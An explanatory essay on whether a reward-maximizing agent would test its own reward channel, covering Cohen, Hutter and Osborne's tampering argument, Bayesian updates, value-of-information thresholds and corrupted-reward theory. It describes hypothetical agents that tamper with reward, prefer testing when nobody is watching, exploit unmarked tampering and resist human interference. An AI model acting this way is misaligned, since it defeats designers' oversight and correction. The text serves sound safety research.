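# Would a reward-maximizing agent experiment on its own reward channel?

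## Two explanations of the same reward, and the claim that an agent would test them

Reinforcement learning is a way to get a computer program, called an agent, to pursue a goal that nobody has written down in full. After each action, the agent receives an observation of its surroundings and a number, the reward, which its designers arrange to be high when things go as they want. The agent learns from experience which actions bring reward, then picks the ones it expects to bring the most.

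Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argued that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would eventually seize control of the machinery that delivers its reward and neglect whatever its designers had hoped to encourage. They used a theory of idealized agents that Hutter had done much to build. In their argument, the agent starts out unsure what its reward depends on, with no desire to seize anything, and interferes with the delivery once, as an experiment, to find out. If a rational agent would decline that experiment, or could manage without it, the explanation of how it goes from honest work to tampering would be rather different.

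### Learning what brings reward

Cohen and Hutter trace the underlying problem to 1933 in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article for general readers in The Conversation. That year, the pathologist William Thompson wondered how a doctor with two untested treatments should assign them, one patient after another, to cure the most people. Giving a patient the treatment that looks worse sacrifices some chance of a cure, but the doctor learns something that may help every later patient. An agent that learns from reward faces the same trade-off.

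*A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* describes reward as a signal of how good the agent's current situation is. The agent's goal is then always to get as much reward as it can, but it has to discover what causes reward in its environment. Programmers can save a chess program much of this work by giving it the rules. Nobody has a program for the real world that they could give an agent, as Cohen points out in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. An agent that acts in the real world must therefore build its own model of it.

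A world-model, in this setting, is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far, plus the agent's next action, and gives a probability for each observation and reward that might come next. The idealized agent of Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, starts with a long list of world-models and a prior weight for each, and revises the weights by Bayes' rule:

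new weight of a model ∝ prior weight × probability the model gave to the observations and rewards that actually came

The agent shifts weight from models that predicted badly to models that predicted well. A model's weight, or credence, is the probability the agent gives to that model being true.

Planning comes next. An *expected-reward maximizer* works out, for each plan open to it, how much total reward the plan would bring if a given model were true. It averages those totals over its models, in proportion to their weights, and picks the plan with the highest average:

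value of a plan = Σ (credence in model) × (total reward of the plan under that model)

The total runs over the agent's *horizon*, the number T of future rewards it cares about. (Cohen and Hutter's formula has no fixed end and gives later rewards less and less weight, but a plain count of T rewards makes the arithmetic easier.) The averaging matters because an agent that planned only on its single most probable model would ignore the possibility that another model is correct, and so would see no gain in finding out.

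### The magic box

Cohen and colleagues use a thought experiment to illustrate the doubt they have in mind. Suppose the designers own a magic box whose screen always correctly shows how good the world is, as a number from 0 to 1. They want an agent that raises this number by making the world better, so the agent has to receive the number. They point a camera at the screen, and a character-recognition program turns the image into a digit string. A wire carries the string to the agent's computer, and the agent receives it as its reward.

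In ordinary life, any measure of how good things are will be flawed, and an agent that maximizes it may do harm for that reason alone. The magic rules out this cause by making the measure perfect, so if something still goes wrong, the fault lies between the screen and the agent. The camera, program, wire and memory that connect them make up the *reward channel*. Every real arrangement has such a channel. Designers who preferred to reward the agent for economic growth could send it figures from a financial data terminal over the internet, and Cohen remarks in the interview that this would make no difference to the argument.

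After some time at work the agent has a record of its actions and the rewards that followed, and it looks for a model that explains them. Two candidates stand out:

- **The distal hypothesis:** the reward equals the number on the box, and so the state of the world that the designers meant to report.
- **The proximal hypothesis:** the reward equals the number the camera sees, or more generally whatever the reward channel delivers.

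Cohen and colleagues write the distal hypothesis as μdist and the proximal one as μprox. The names refer to distance from the agent's own computation. The proximal hypothesis is a family of hypotheses, because the reward might equal what the camera records, what travels down the wire, or what ends up in a memory cell. Interference would have to occur at a different point along the channel for each one, but they all differ from the distal hypothesis in the same way.

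Both hypotheses fit the record perfectly. Say the box has shown 0.41, then 0.44, then 0.43. Nothing has ever come between the screen and the lens, so the camera has read 0.41, 0.44 and 0.43, and those are the rewards that arrived. Each hypothesis gave each of those rewards a probability of 1. Write *p* for the agent's credence in the proximal hypothesis and suppose, for illustration, that it began at 0.3, with the other 0.7 on the distal one. Bayes' rule then gives

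*p* after the first reward = (0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 1) = 0.3

and the same again after the ten-thousandth. Nor does it help to suppose that the agent allows for noise. If both hypotheses gave each matching reward a probability of 0.9, the factor of 0.9 would appear above and below the line and cancel. As long as the channel works properly, more experience of the same kind leaves the agent exactly as unsure as it was at the start.

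The two hypotheses nonetheless imply different ways to maximize reward. If the distal one is true, the agent can get a reward of 1 only by making the world as good as it can be. If the proximal one is true, it can also get a reward of 1 by holding a card with "1" written on it in front of the lens, which is much easier. An agent that cares about a long run of future rewards would therefore benefit from knowing which is true. A *test* is an action for which the hypotheses predict different rewards, so the agent can use the next reward to tell them apart. In Cohen's example, the agent puts a piece of paper with a different number on it between the screen and the camera. Cohen expects the reward to match the number on the paper.

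One of the interviewers suggested that the designers might settle the matter in advance by holding up the paper themselves a few times during training and marking those rewards as false. Cohen replied that the mark has to reach the agent too. If the designers press a button that means "this reward does not count", the distal hypothesis still fits unchanged, and the proximal one fits with a small amendment: the reward equals what the camera sees, except when someone presses the button. The agent may give the amended version somewhat less credence at the outset because it is a little more complicated, but the staged examples do not refute it. The abstract of the 2022 paper states the point generally. An agent may conclude that the sending of the reward itself was what satisfied the designers, and "no observation can refute that."

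### Where the idea came from

Theorists had worried about agents that control their own rewards for years before anyone discussed such an agent running an experiment. Controlling one's own reward is usually called wireheading, a term that *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) traces to laboratory rats in the 1950s that neglected to eat so they could activate a wire to their brains' pleasure centers.

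In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau formalized the worry. They placed a "delusion box" between the environment and the agent. The box rewrites the agent's inputs according to a program the agent supplies as part of its action. Their reward-seeking agent programs the box to show it a reward of 1 forever. Let P be the agent's probability that such a box exists, and *r̄* the average reward it would get without using it. Using the box is worth at least P × 1. Leaving it alone is worth at most P × *r̄* + (1 − P) × 1, on the generous assumption that the agent would get full reward in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box once P exceeds 1 / (2 − *r̄*), and possibly sooner. For an agent that averages 0.5, the threshold is two-thirds.

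The only uncertainty in that calculation is whether the box exists. Ring and Orseau define their agent's utility as the number that arrives, so it has no doubt about what reward is. In the magic box example's terms, it holds the proximal hypothesis from the start. They also assume that it has already explored enough to make P as high as the argument requires. Their argument therefore doesn't address whether an agent would find it worthwhile to learn what reward depends on.

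The missing distinction appeared in stages. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) separated two quantities that earlier work had treated as one. These were an inner reward, which a judge gives based on the true state of the world, and the observed reward, which the agent receives after any distortion. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) applied the distinction to the agent's own models. An agent in a sealed room with a human operator could model its reward either as what the operator gives or as what the computer has stored, and both models would be accurate as long as nobody had tampered with the memory. They biased the agent's prior toward the harmless kind of model. Except in episodes where a human chose its actions, their agent also planned using only its most probable model, so the rival model gave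 it no motive to experiment.

The motive appears a year later, in an appendix to Cohen and Hutter's paper. In their example, an operator in Oxford types rewards at a keyboard. Under one model the reward is the number entered, and under another it is how satisfied the operators are. Cohen and Hutter wrote that an agent that weighs both models "would benefit from experimenting with wireheading", since it could then adjust its strategy to whichever model was right. They offered the remark informally, as a reason to prefer a more cautious design. Two years later, with Osborne, they made it central to an argument about advanced agents in general.

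### The six assumptions

That argument rests on six assumptions, which run as follows in words close to Cohen's own:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent will generate hypotheses about its unknown environment at least as well as a human does.
2. An advanced agent that plans under uncertainty is likely to understand the costs and benefits of learning, and to act rationally on that understanding.
3. An advanced agent is unlikely to have a large inductive bias against the proximal hypothesis and in favor of the distal one, which its designers want it to learn. (An inductive bias is a leaning that the agent has before it sees any data.)
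4. The cost of experimenting to disentangle the two hypotheses is small according to both.
5. If no theoretical argument could conceivably rule out some achievement, it is probably possible for an agent with a rich enough range of actions.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent is likely to beat a suboptimal agent in a game, if winning is possible.

Assumptions 5 and 6 concern what happens after the test, not whether the agent would run it. An agent that believes the proximal hypothesis would try to keep a 1 in front of the camera for as long as possible. The Conversation piece describes such an agent using all available energy to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and human interference. Assumption 5 makes this takeover possible, and Assumption 6 makes it succeed.

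Under Assumption 1, the agent considers both hypotheses. Cohen defends this with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each. To do well, it has to spend the first few plays of each game working out what scores points. Some researchers, including Alex Turner, have objected that training by reward need not produce an agent that seeks reward. The disagreement is partly about words, since Cohen grants that an agent convinced of the distal hypothesis behaves exactly like one that, in his critics' terms, simply wants to win at chess. The rest is substantive, and the video game example only partly settles it. The example shows that a versatile agent must be able to reason about where its reward comes from, but not that it would do so in the middle of a task that never seemed to require it.

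Assumption 3 fails for some agents, as Cohen acknowledges. For a program that has only ever seen chessboards, "reward comes from winning" is a far simpler theory than one involving a planet, a computer and a memory cell that records the result. Such a program would give the proximal hypothesis so little credence that testing it would be a waste of time. But an agent that does useful work in the world needs to understand cameras and computers anyway, so representing the proximal hypothesis adds hardly any complexity. If such an agent takes both hypotheses seriously, whether it would experiment on its own reward channel depends on Assumptions 2 and 4.

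Assumption 2 is about the agent's reasoning, not its curiosity, since a rational agent skips a test when it is already nearly certain of the answer or has too few rewards ahead of it to benefit from knowing. Cohen regards the assumption as likely to hold by default but not inevitable, since he and Hutter had designed an agent that violates it. Assumption 4 is about the world as each hypothesis represents it. Cohen thinks it very likely, because a brilliant agent with many possible actions can usually find an experiment that loses little reward. The phrase "according to both" makes this a stronger assumption, because the agent must expect only a small loss from the piece of paper even supposing that the distal hypothesis is true and its reward therefore depends on the very thing its designers care about.

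## What a test of the reward channel consists of and what it shows

What the agent gives up to run the test matters only if the result would be informative. Suppose the box reads 0.6, and the agent writes "1" on a sheet of paper and holds it between the screen and the camera. Under the distal hypothesis, the next reward will be 0.6, because the world is as good as it was before and the box still reads 0.6. Under the proximal hypothesis, it will be 1, because the camera now sees a 1. The agent can therefore distinguish the two hypotheses from a single reward.

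If the equipment works as designed, that reward is 1. Cohen and Hutter write in The Conversation that the agent then remembers a reward that matched the camera and differed from the box, so it can no longer believe that past rewards have always matched the box.

*Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, a University of Oxford news article about the same research, describes a version of the experiment without a magic box. The agent considers the possibility that it gets reward when its camera detects a human smile, and tests this by gluing a photograph of a smiling person onto the camera's sensor. If it then gets reward while nobody nearby is smiling, the result favors the hypothesis that reward depends on what the camera detects rather than on a person actually smiling.

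A sheet of paper has an advantage over glue because the agent can remove it. The paper blocks the camera through which the agent normally reads the box, so during the test the agent needs another reason to think that the box still shows 0.6. A second view of the screen would provide one. So would readings of 0.6 just before the paper goes up and just after it comes down, since the number is unlikely to have risen to its maximum and fallen back in the few seconds between them.

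The number on the sheet doesn't have to be 1. A sheet reading 0.2 would distinguish between the hypotheses equally well, but one reading 0.6 would not distinguish between them at all.

### What one reward does to the agent's credence

Suppose the agent starts out fairly sure of the distal hypothesis, with a credence of only *p* = 0.10 in the proximal one. Suppose also that it has a 1% chance of misreading the reward, taking one of the two numbers for the other. A reward that reads as 1 then has a probability of 0.99 under the proximal hypothesis and 0.01 under the distal one, and Bayes' rule gives

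*p* after one test = (0.10 × 0.99) / (0.10 × 0.99 + 0.90 × 0.01) = 0.099 / 0.108 ≈ 0.92

The agent began with odds of 1 to 9 on the proximal hypothesis. Each reward of 1 is 99 times as probable under that hypothesis as under its rival, so each test that yields one multiplies the odds by 99. The first test raises them to 11 to 1 and the second to 1,089 to 1, a credence above 0.99.

The second factor of 99 assumes that the two chances of error are independent. If some quirk of the first sheet caused a misreading, the same sheet would probably cause it again, so a careful agent would write a different number the second time. However, the 1% figure understates the strength of the test, because it assigns the whole chance of error to a single wrong number. If a misreading were equally likely to produce any of the hundred other two-decimal numbers from 0.00 to 1.00, a mistaken 1 would have a probability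 of only 0.0001 under the distal hypothesis. One test would then be enough to raise *p* from 0.10 to above 0.99.

Ordinary work multiplies the odds by 1 each time, so it doesn't change them. To change them, the agent has to make the camera's number differ from the box's, unless an accident does so, such as a bird settling on the lens.

### Why the result is lopsided

If the reward had instead stayed at 0.6, the same calculation would have lowered *p* from 0.10 to about 0.001, and the agent would have had good reason to reject the hypothesis that its reward equals what this camera sees.

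The agent would not have had good reason to drop the proximal hypothesis in general. The designers might have secretly installed a second camera, in which case the agent has only discovered that its reward takes another route, and it can look for that route. By definition, the reward channel includes everything up to the point of receipt, so the agent always receives what the channel delivers. An experiment can therefore refute the simple distal hypothesis, or a mistaken guess about where the channel runs, but not the proximal hypothesis as such.

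This helps explain a puzzling phrase in the abstract by Cohen and colleagues, which states that their idealized agent "can never disambiguate the message from the referent". The message is the reward, and the referent is whatever the designers meant it to report. The paper-and-camera test can count decisively only against the idea that reward depends on the referent, even though it looks like an attempt to tell the two apart. It can show that the agent is still rewarded when the message is false, but no result could show that the message is irrelevant.

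The comparison is not quite fair, however, because it considers many versions of the proximal hypothesis but only one exact version of the distal hypothesis, which can also have many versions.

### The distal hypothesis with an exception

One hypothesis is that the reward equals the box's number unless something covers the camera, in which case it equals whatever the cover shows. This hypothesis also predicted a reward of 1, so the test does not rule it out.

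Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, gave hypotheses of this kind a formal shape. Each state of the world has a true reward, and a "corruption function" C turns it into the reward that the agent observes:

observed reward in state s = C_s(true reward in state s)

C leaves the number unchanged in most states, but it turns every number into 1 in the state where the sheet is up. "Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" gives the example of a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading.

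We can see how the exception changes the calculation by moving 0.02 of the agent's credence from the simple distal hypothesis to the version with an exception, while keeping the chance of misreading at 1%.

| Hypothesis | Before | After one test | After two tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distal, simple | 0.88 | 0.07 | below 0.001 |
| Distal, with an exception for a covered camera | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
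| Proximal | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.83 |

The simple distal hypothesis loses almost all its credence, as before. The proximal hypothesis began with five times the credence of the version with an exception, and that ratio stays the same after two tests or two hundred, so its credence can never rise above five-sixths on this kind of evidence. The agent that reached a credence above 0.99 had only two hypotheses to choose from.

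How much doubt this leaves depends on the agent's prior. Everitt and colleagues proved that if an agent must allow for every possible combination of true reward and corruption, any strategy's worst-case shortfall in true reward, compared with an agent that knew the truth, is at least half the largest shortfall that any strategy could suffer. This is because every combination has a mirror image that produces the same observations. For example, an observed 0.6 could be a true 0.6 reported correctly, or a true 0.4 reported through a channel that subtracts the true reward from 1. If the robot avoids the shower and bakes cakes, it has to consider that the cake readings might be the corrupt ones.

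An agent that favors simple hypotheses gives little credence to the hypothesis that the reward channel runs backwards. It also gives somewhat less credence to a distal hypothesis with an exception than to one without. But these preferences come from the agent's prior, and the test with the sheet of paper does not confirm them.

Much of the remaining doubt also makes no difference to what an expected-reward maximizer does. Suppose the agent next leaves the lens clear and sends a false 1 down the wire. If the reward is 1 again, the distal hypothesis needs an exception for wires as well as for covered cameras. Once its exceptions cover every kind of interference with the channel, it predicts the same reward as the proximal hypothesis for every plan, so the agent would plan the same way whichever hypothesis it believed.

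Some exceptions make a practical difference. The hypothesis that the cover's number counts until somebody notices makes the same predictions as the proximal hypothesis for the few seconds of the test, but different ones for the following year. The agent learns from a brief test that a brief interruption yields reward, but it needs further grounds for thinking that a permanent one would.

### The wire and the memory cell

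The proximal family has internal disagreements of its own. The hypotheses that reward equals what travels down the wire, or what ends up in a memory cell, both predicted 1 when the sheet went up. Their credences therefore rise by the same factor as the camera's, and their standing relative to each other does not change. To separate them, the agent would have to interfere further along the channel. With the box at 0.6 throughout, the predictions are:

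| What the agent does | Reward if it equals the box's number | Reward if it equals what the camera sees | Reward if it equals what the wire carries | Reward if it equals what the memory cell holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds up a sheet reading 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Leaves the lens clear and sends a 1 down the wire | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Writes a 1 into the memory cell and touches nothing else | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |

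An agent that tests the channel from the outside inward needs a separate test for each link. If it started at the memory cell instead, a reward of 1 would refute the other three hypotheses in the table at once, but its first experiment would be on the computer it runs on.

The agent may see little point in going past the camera. A card in front of the lens sends a 1 down the whole channel, so using the card is the best action under the camera, wire and memory-cell hypotheses alike. The best action would differ between them only if something went wrong along the channel. When an interviewer on Hear This Idea asked Cohen about these ever more proximal models, he replied that once the agent is almost certain of maximal reward, it has less reason to do things nobody has done before, such as breaking apart the computer, because they might go wrong.

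The agent may therefore settle on a link that no experiment has singled out. *Reward button alignment*, an essay about machines that people reward by pressing a button, gives a different reason why a learner might stop partway along the chain. The press is conspicuous and reliably comes just before the reward, so the learning process easily assigns credit to it by association, without any experiment.

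### Marking the false rewards

The proposal to stage the experiment during training and mark the resulting rewards as invalid also involves a button. The proximal hypothesis can still fit the evidence if it includes a clause about the button. Cohen points out that this clause can give any number for the times when somebody is pressing the button, since the agent receives no valid reward then that could contradict it.

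A rough calculation shows how much the added complication could help the designers. Suppose the agent halves a hypothesis's prior weight for every extra bit needed to write it down, and the clause adds ten bits to the proximal hypothesis. The odds on that hypothesis then fall by a factor of 1,024, from 1 to 9 to about 1 to 9,200. If the agent still tests, with the same 1% chance of misreading, its credence in the hypothesis rises to about 0.01 after one test, 0.52 after two and 0.99 after three. The added complication therefore requires two more tests, each using one sheet of paper.

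The button therefore protects the designers only if it makes the proximal hypothesis so improbable that the agent never runs the first test. Cohen thinks a series of such moves might achieve this by making the proximal hypothesis increasingly complicated relative to the distal one. He would like other researchers to work out whether the approach is reasonable.

Another difficulty is that if somebody presses the button while the agent's own sheet is in front of the camera, no valid reward arrives and the agent learns nothing about the camera. A test is therefore useful only if the designers fail to mark it, most likely because they have not noticed it. *Reward Function Design* describes a similar problem with punishing a machine for misconduct: the learner can't distinguish a penalty for lying and stealing from a penalty for getting caught. The marked examples likewise fit both the rule "tampered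 rewards don't count" and the rule "tampered rewards don't count when someone notices". The two rules differ only for tampering that goes unnoticed, which the designers cannot mark.

### Whether the agent has learned its goal

Suppose the agent is nearly certain from its tests that a card in front of the lens brings a reward of 1. It has learned how the signal behaves, but whether it should pursue the card seems to be a separate question. Everitt and colleagues use a world with only two states to show why the rewards themselves may not answer that question.

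Each of the two states is truly worth either 0 or 1, and the agent knows that at most one of them gives a corrupt reading. It receives a reward of 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. Both readings may be right, or the first state may really be worth 1, or the second may really be worth 0. The agent can rule out only the case in which both readings are wrong. It learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it never gets evidence against a corrupt reading that makes the state look good, as when its camera is covered.

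The remedy is to let the agent also learn about each state from other states, for instance from a supervisor's careful evaluation of a situation that the agent is not currently in. If the agent gets the same two values, 0 and 1, from both states, those values must be correct, because they could be wrong only if both states were corrupt, and the agent has already ruled that out. In larger worlds with at most *q* corrupt states, a majority vote determines the true reward of any state that the agent can observe from more than 2*q* states.

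An expected-reward maximizer gains nothing from settling the further question for its own sake. It values a plan only by the sum of the rewards it expects to receive, so once it knows what the signal will do under each plan, it knows which plan is best. If the card brings 1 at every step and honest work brings 0.6, the agent chooses the card, even if it fully understands that the box behind it still reads 0.6. An agent built to maximize true reward could hold the same beliefs and leave the card alone. Everitt and colleagues expect both kinds of agent to start by learning about their environment, so someone who saw an agent holding up the card could not yet tell which kind it was.

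Designers cannot make an agent behave differently from a reward maximizer just by having it treat its reward as evidence about what is valuable. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* shows this with a chess example. The agent has a credence of 2/3 that losing is worth −1 and 1/3 that it is worth 1, so it values a loss with a working sensor at −1/3. A neutral position is worth 0 in both cases. If the agent can lose while jamming its sensor at 1, it foresees that it will take the reading as accurate and conclude that losing was worth 1. It therefore prefers to lose with a jammed sensor. In general, an agent that receives reward *r* discards every theory of value that does not assign *r* to its current state, so it always values that state at *r* and chooses exactly as a reward maximizer would.

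The paper compares this to looking for milk in the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of one's eyes. An agent that assumes the reading is accurate cannot represent the possibility that the picture is only a picture. That would require something like the distal hypothesis with an exception. Once the exception covers every kind of interference, it makes no difference to a reward maximizer.

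## When the information is worth its price

An expected-reward maximizer gives up reward to learn something only if it expects to earn more than that back by acting on what it learns. The *value of information* is the size of the expected gain, before the agent subtracts whatever the learning costs:

value of information = (expected reward if the agent learns first and then picks a plan) − (expected reward if it picks a plan now)

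Suppose an agent can either work honestly or cover the camera with a card that reads "1". Honest work earns 0.8 a step under either hypothesis about its reward. Covering the camera earns 1 a step if the proximal hypothesis is true, but only 0.3 if the distal one is, because the agent is neglecting its work and the number on the box drops. As before, *p* is the agent's credence in the proximal hypothesis.

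Suppose somebody could tell the agent, for nothing, which hypothesis is true. It would cover the camera in one case and work in the other, so its expected reward per step would be

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0.8 = 0.8 + 0.2*p*

Without the answer, the agent expects 0.8 a step from working and *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0.3 = 0.3 + 0.7*p* from covering the camera. Working is better unless *p* exceeds 5/7, or about 0.71. Below 5/7, the answer is worth 0.2*p* a step, or 0.02 for an agent with a credence of 0.10. Above 5/7, the agent would cover the camera anyway, and the answer is worth 0.5(1 − *p*) a step because the agent might learn that covering is a mistake. The answer is worth most at 5/7, where the two plans look equally good, and its value falls to zero as the agent becomes certain of either hypothesis.

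### Why free information never hurts

The value never drops below zero in this example, and this holds in general. L. J. Savage in 1954 and I. J. Good in 1967 each proved that free information never has negative expected value for anyone who updates by Bayes' rule, as Graves (1989) recounts in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*.

The proof takes a few lines. Let A be the plan that looks best now. Whatever result *e* the agent learns, it can still carry out A afterwards, so the plan it then picks must look at least as good as A does:

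expected reward of the best plan, given *e* ≥ expected reward of A, given *e*

We can now average both sides over the possible results, weighted by probability. The left side becomes the expected reward of learning first and then choosing. The right side becomes the expected reward of A under the agent's current credences, because an agent that uses Bayes' rule expects its future credences to average to its current ones. The value of information is the left side minus the right, so it is at least zero. It is greater than zero exactly when some possible result would make another plan better than A.

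Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, proved a version of this result for an agent that does not know its reward function, the rule that assigns a reward to each state. He compared an agent that learns the true function before it picks a plan with one that must plan for the average of the candidate functions. The first does at least as well, because the average of the maximums is never smaller than the maximum of the averages. In the example, the average of the maximums is 0.8 + 0.2*p*, and the maximum of the averages is the larger of 0.8 and 0.3 + 0.7*p*. Turner also asked when the value of learning the true function is small. In the example, it is small when the agent is already nearly certain, or when the card would earn hardly more than honest work.

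The theorem has three conditions: the agent gives up no reward to learn, learning changes nothing else, and the agent updates by Bayes' rule. Putting a sheet of paper in front of the camera breaks the first condition, since the agent gives up 0.5 reward a step if the distal hypothesis is true. It may also break the second. If somebody notices the sheet and shuts the agent down, the agent can no longer carry out plan A, so the first step of the proof fails.

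The third condition matters because the agent has to trust its future self to use the result sensibly. Suppose an agent with a credence of 0.10 foresaw that it would cover the camera for good whatever it learned. It would then expect a reward of 0.37 a step if it learned the answer and 0.8 if it didn't, so it would have reason to avoid the answer even if getting it lost no reward. The result doesn't have to be clear, though. Graves extended the theorem to evidence that shifts the agent's credences without making it certain of anything, such as a reward that it may have misread.

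### What a one-step test has to earn

The agent can buy the answer by covering the camera for one step. Assume for the moment that it reads the resulting reward without error. If the proximal hypothesis is true, the test earns 1 and the agent leaves the card up for the other *T* − 1 steps, for a total of *T*. If the distal hypothesis is true, the test earns 0.3 and the agent goes back to work, for a total of 0.8*T* − 0.5. Steady work would have earned 0.8*T* in both cases, so

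expected gain from testing = 0.2*pT* − 0.5(1 − *p*)

The agent risks a single loss of 0.5 for the chance of an extra 0.2 on every reward it cares about. The test beats steady work when the odds on the proximal hypothesis, *p* / (1 − *p*), are greater than 2.5 / *T*.

| Rewards the agent cares about (*T*) | The test pays if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 71% |
| 5 | 33% |
| 10 | 20% |
| 100 | 2.4% |
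| 1,000 | 0.25% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00025% |

With only one reward to come, the agent has no later choice to improve, so it covers the camera only if it expects a larger reward from doing so than from working. The threshold credence is still 5/7. An agent with a credence of 0.10 would lose 0.35 on average by testing at *T* = 5. It starts to gain on average at *T* = 23, and at *T* = 1,000 it expects 19.55 more than the 800 from steady work.

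On Hear This Idea, Cohen said an agent should not bother to test if it thinks one hypothesis is a billion times more likely than the other and cares about only the next five rewards. With the payoffs above, either condition alone would usually be enough to rule out testing. An agent that cares about only five rewards should not test even if it gives the proximal hypothesis odds of 1 to 3. An agent that puts the odds at one in a billion should not test unless it cares about more than 2.5 billion rewards, or about 79 years at one reward a second. By contrast, he said testing is obviously right for an agent that will be acting for a while longer, finds the two hypotheses comparably plausible and can test them without giving up much.

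The threshold also depends on how much reward honest work earns. If it earned 0.99 a step, the card could add only 0.01 to each reward, while a failed test would lose the agent 0.69. At *T* = 1,000, the test would then be worthwhile only if *p* exceeded about 6.5%, compared with 0.25% when work earns 0.8. Making honest work more rewarding therefore weakens the motive to test, but an agent that cares about a million rewards would still test at a credence of less than 0.01%.

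The calculation also makes a more doubtful assumption, that a card which works for one step will work for the other 999. This matters because the value of testing depends on how many rewards the agent could go on improving. Suppose the designers always took the card down after ten steps, prevented the agent from putting it back and did nothing else. The agent could then improve only ten rewards, so it would test only if *p* exceeded 20%, however long its horizon.

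### Planning over future beliefs

The comparison so far assumed that "test, then choose" was among the plans the agent considered. Bayes-adaptive planning is a method that includes it. An ordinary planner estimates how much reward it can expect from each situation it might get into. A Bayes-adaptive planner also counts its own beliefs as part of the situation. *Knowledge is Reward* (Ambrogioni, 2021) illustrates this with a Caribbean island where somebody has buried treasure. Being on the island is worth more to a person who knows about the treasure, because that person will dig for it instead of sunbathing.

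For the agent with the camera, the situation consists of its credence *p* and the number of steps left, *n*. If it works, it earns 0.8 and moves to a situation with the same credence and one step fewer. If it covers the camera, the reward tells it which hypothesis is true. It then faces *n* − 1 steps worth 1 each if the proximal hypothesis turned out to be right, or 0.8 each if the distal one did. Covering is therefore worth

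*p* × [1 + (*n* − 1)] + (1 − *p*) × [0.3 + 0.8(*n* − 1)]

The planner works backward from the last step, choosing the better option at each one. With one step left, it covers the camera if *p* is above 5/7. With two steps left, covering is worth 1.1 + 0.9*p* and working twice is worth 1.6, so the threshold falls to 5/9. With five steps left, it is 1/3. The threshold drops because the agent can use what it learns from covering the camera in later steps, so it experiments even though the formula includes no reward for learning.

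Programmers often add such a credit as a bonus for discovering something new. Ambrogioni notes that a curiosity bonus makes information rewarding in itself, while a Bayes-adaptive agent values information only for the additional reward it makes possible. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) describes how an agent that gathers information indiscriminately may spend its whole life on irrelevant facts, like the curious agents in a well-known experiment that got stuck in front of a television showing noise. The paper quotes Ronald Howard, an early theorist of the value of information, who remarked that losing one's fortune on the stock market and eating a whale steak for supper carry the same amount of information if they are equally probable.

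A Bayes-adaptive agent would ignore the television. For the same reason, once it knew that the card worked, it would not give up reward to test the wire or the memory cell unless the result could change its plan.

The agent's tendency to experiment depends on this kind of planning. Thompson sampling, a popular shortcut for handling uncertainty, leads to different behavior. The agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its credences and acts as if it were true. With a credence of 0.10 in the proximal hypothesis, it would draw that hypothesis one time in ten and cover the camera, even at *T* = 5, where that loses reward on average. But it would never hold up a sheet reading 0.2, however informative that was and however little reward it lost, because no hypothesis makes such a sheet the best way to earn reward. Ambrogioni makes the same point about asking a question or consulting a map.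 These actions serve only to inform, so an agent that always acts as though it already knew the truth never learns to take them.

### Paying to see a reward

Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, studied a simple formal case of buying information about reward. Their agent always collects its reward but must pay a fixed fee, *c*, each time it observes how much it received. It aims to maximize total reward minus total fees. They had in mind tasks such as clinical trials, in which the reward is a patient's outcome and measuring it requires an expensive medical test.

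Cohen's agent sees all its rewards without paying a fee, but the rewards from honest work do not help it choose between the hypotheses. To get a reward that does help, it has to give something up, and this sacrifice takes the place of the fee.

In the basic version of the problem, the agent repeatedly picks from a fixed set of options. Krueger and colleagues showed that its best strategy is to look at the rewards for a while at the start, accepting the fee, and then stop for good. An agent that declines to look now will know no more at the next step and will have fewer steps left in which to use an answer, so if looking is not worth the fee now, it will not be worth it later. The same reasoning applies to the camera, where the agent loses 0.2*p* for each step it delays. The agent should test immediately if it would benefit, and otherwise never, unless its credence rises or it gets a chance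 to test with less to lose, for instance when nobody is watching.

To decide how often to pay, Krueger and colleagues estimated the value of information by imagining two agents, one that knows the reward in question and one that doesn't. They averaged the difference in what the two would earn over the environments that the agent considers possible. With *E* rounds remaining and a setting *k* for how eager the agent is to look, their rule is

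number of looks = *k* × *E* × (value of information per round) / *c*

The worked example fits this rule closely. The value of information is 0.2*p* per step, the expected loss from a test is 0.5(1 − *p*), and *T* steps remain. With *k* = 1, the rule allows 0.4*T* × *p* / (1 − *p*) looks. This number is one exactly when the odds are 2.5 / *T*, the threshold found above. At a credence of 0.10 and a horizon of 1,000, the rule allows 44 looks, many more than the agent needs. Krueger and colleagues studied rewards that vary randomly between occasions, so their agents had to look repeatedly to learn an average.

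They also warned against judging each observation on its own. One more observation usually leaves the agent's favorite option unchanged, so an agent that considers only the next one concludes that observing is worthless and stops too early. This can happen with the camera too. Suppose the agent has a credence of only 0.01 and, as in the earlier calculation, a 1% chance of taking one possible reward for the other. A reading of 1 would raise its credence to 0.50, which is still below 5/7, so it would go back to work whatever it read. A single test would therefore lose 0.49 on average. But a second reading of 1 would raise the credence to 0.99. An agent that plans to test once, test again if it reads a 1, and leave the card up only after two such readings can expect to gain about 1.4 over 1,000 steps.

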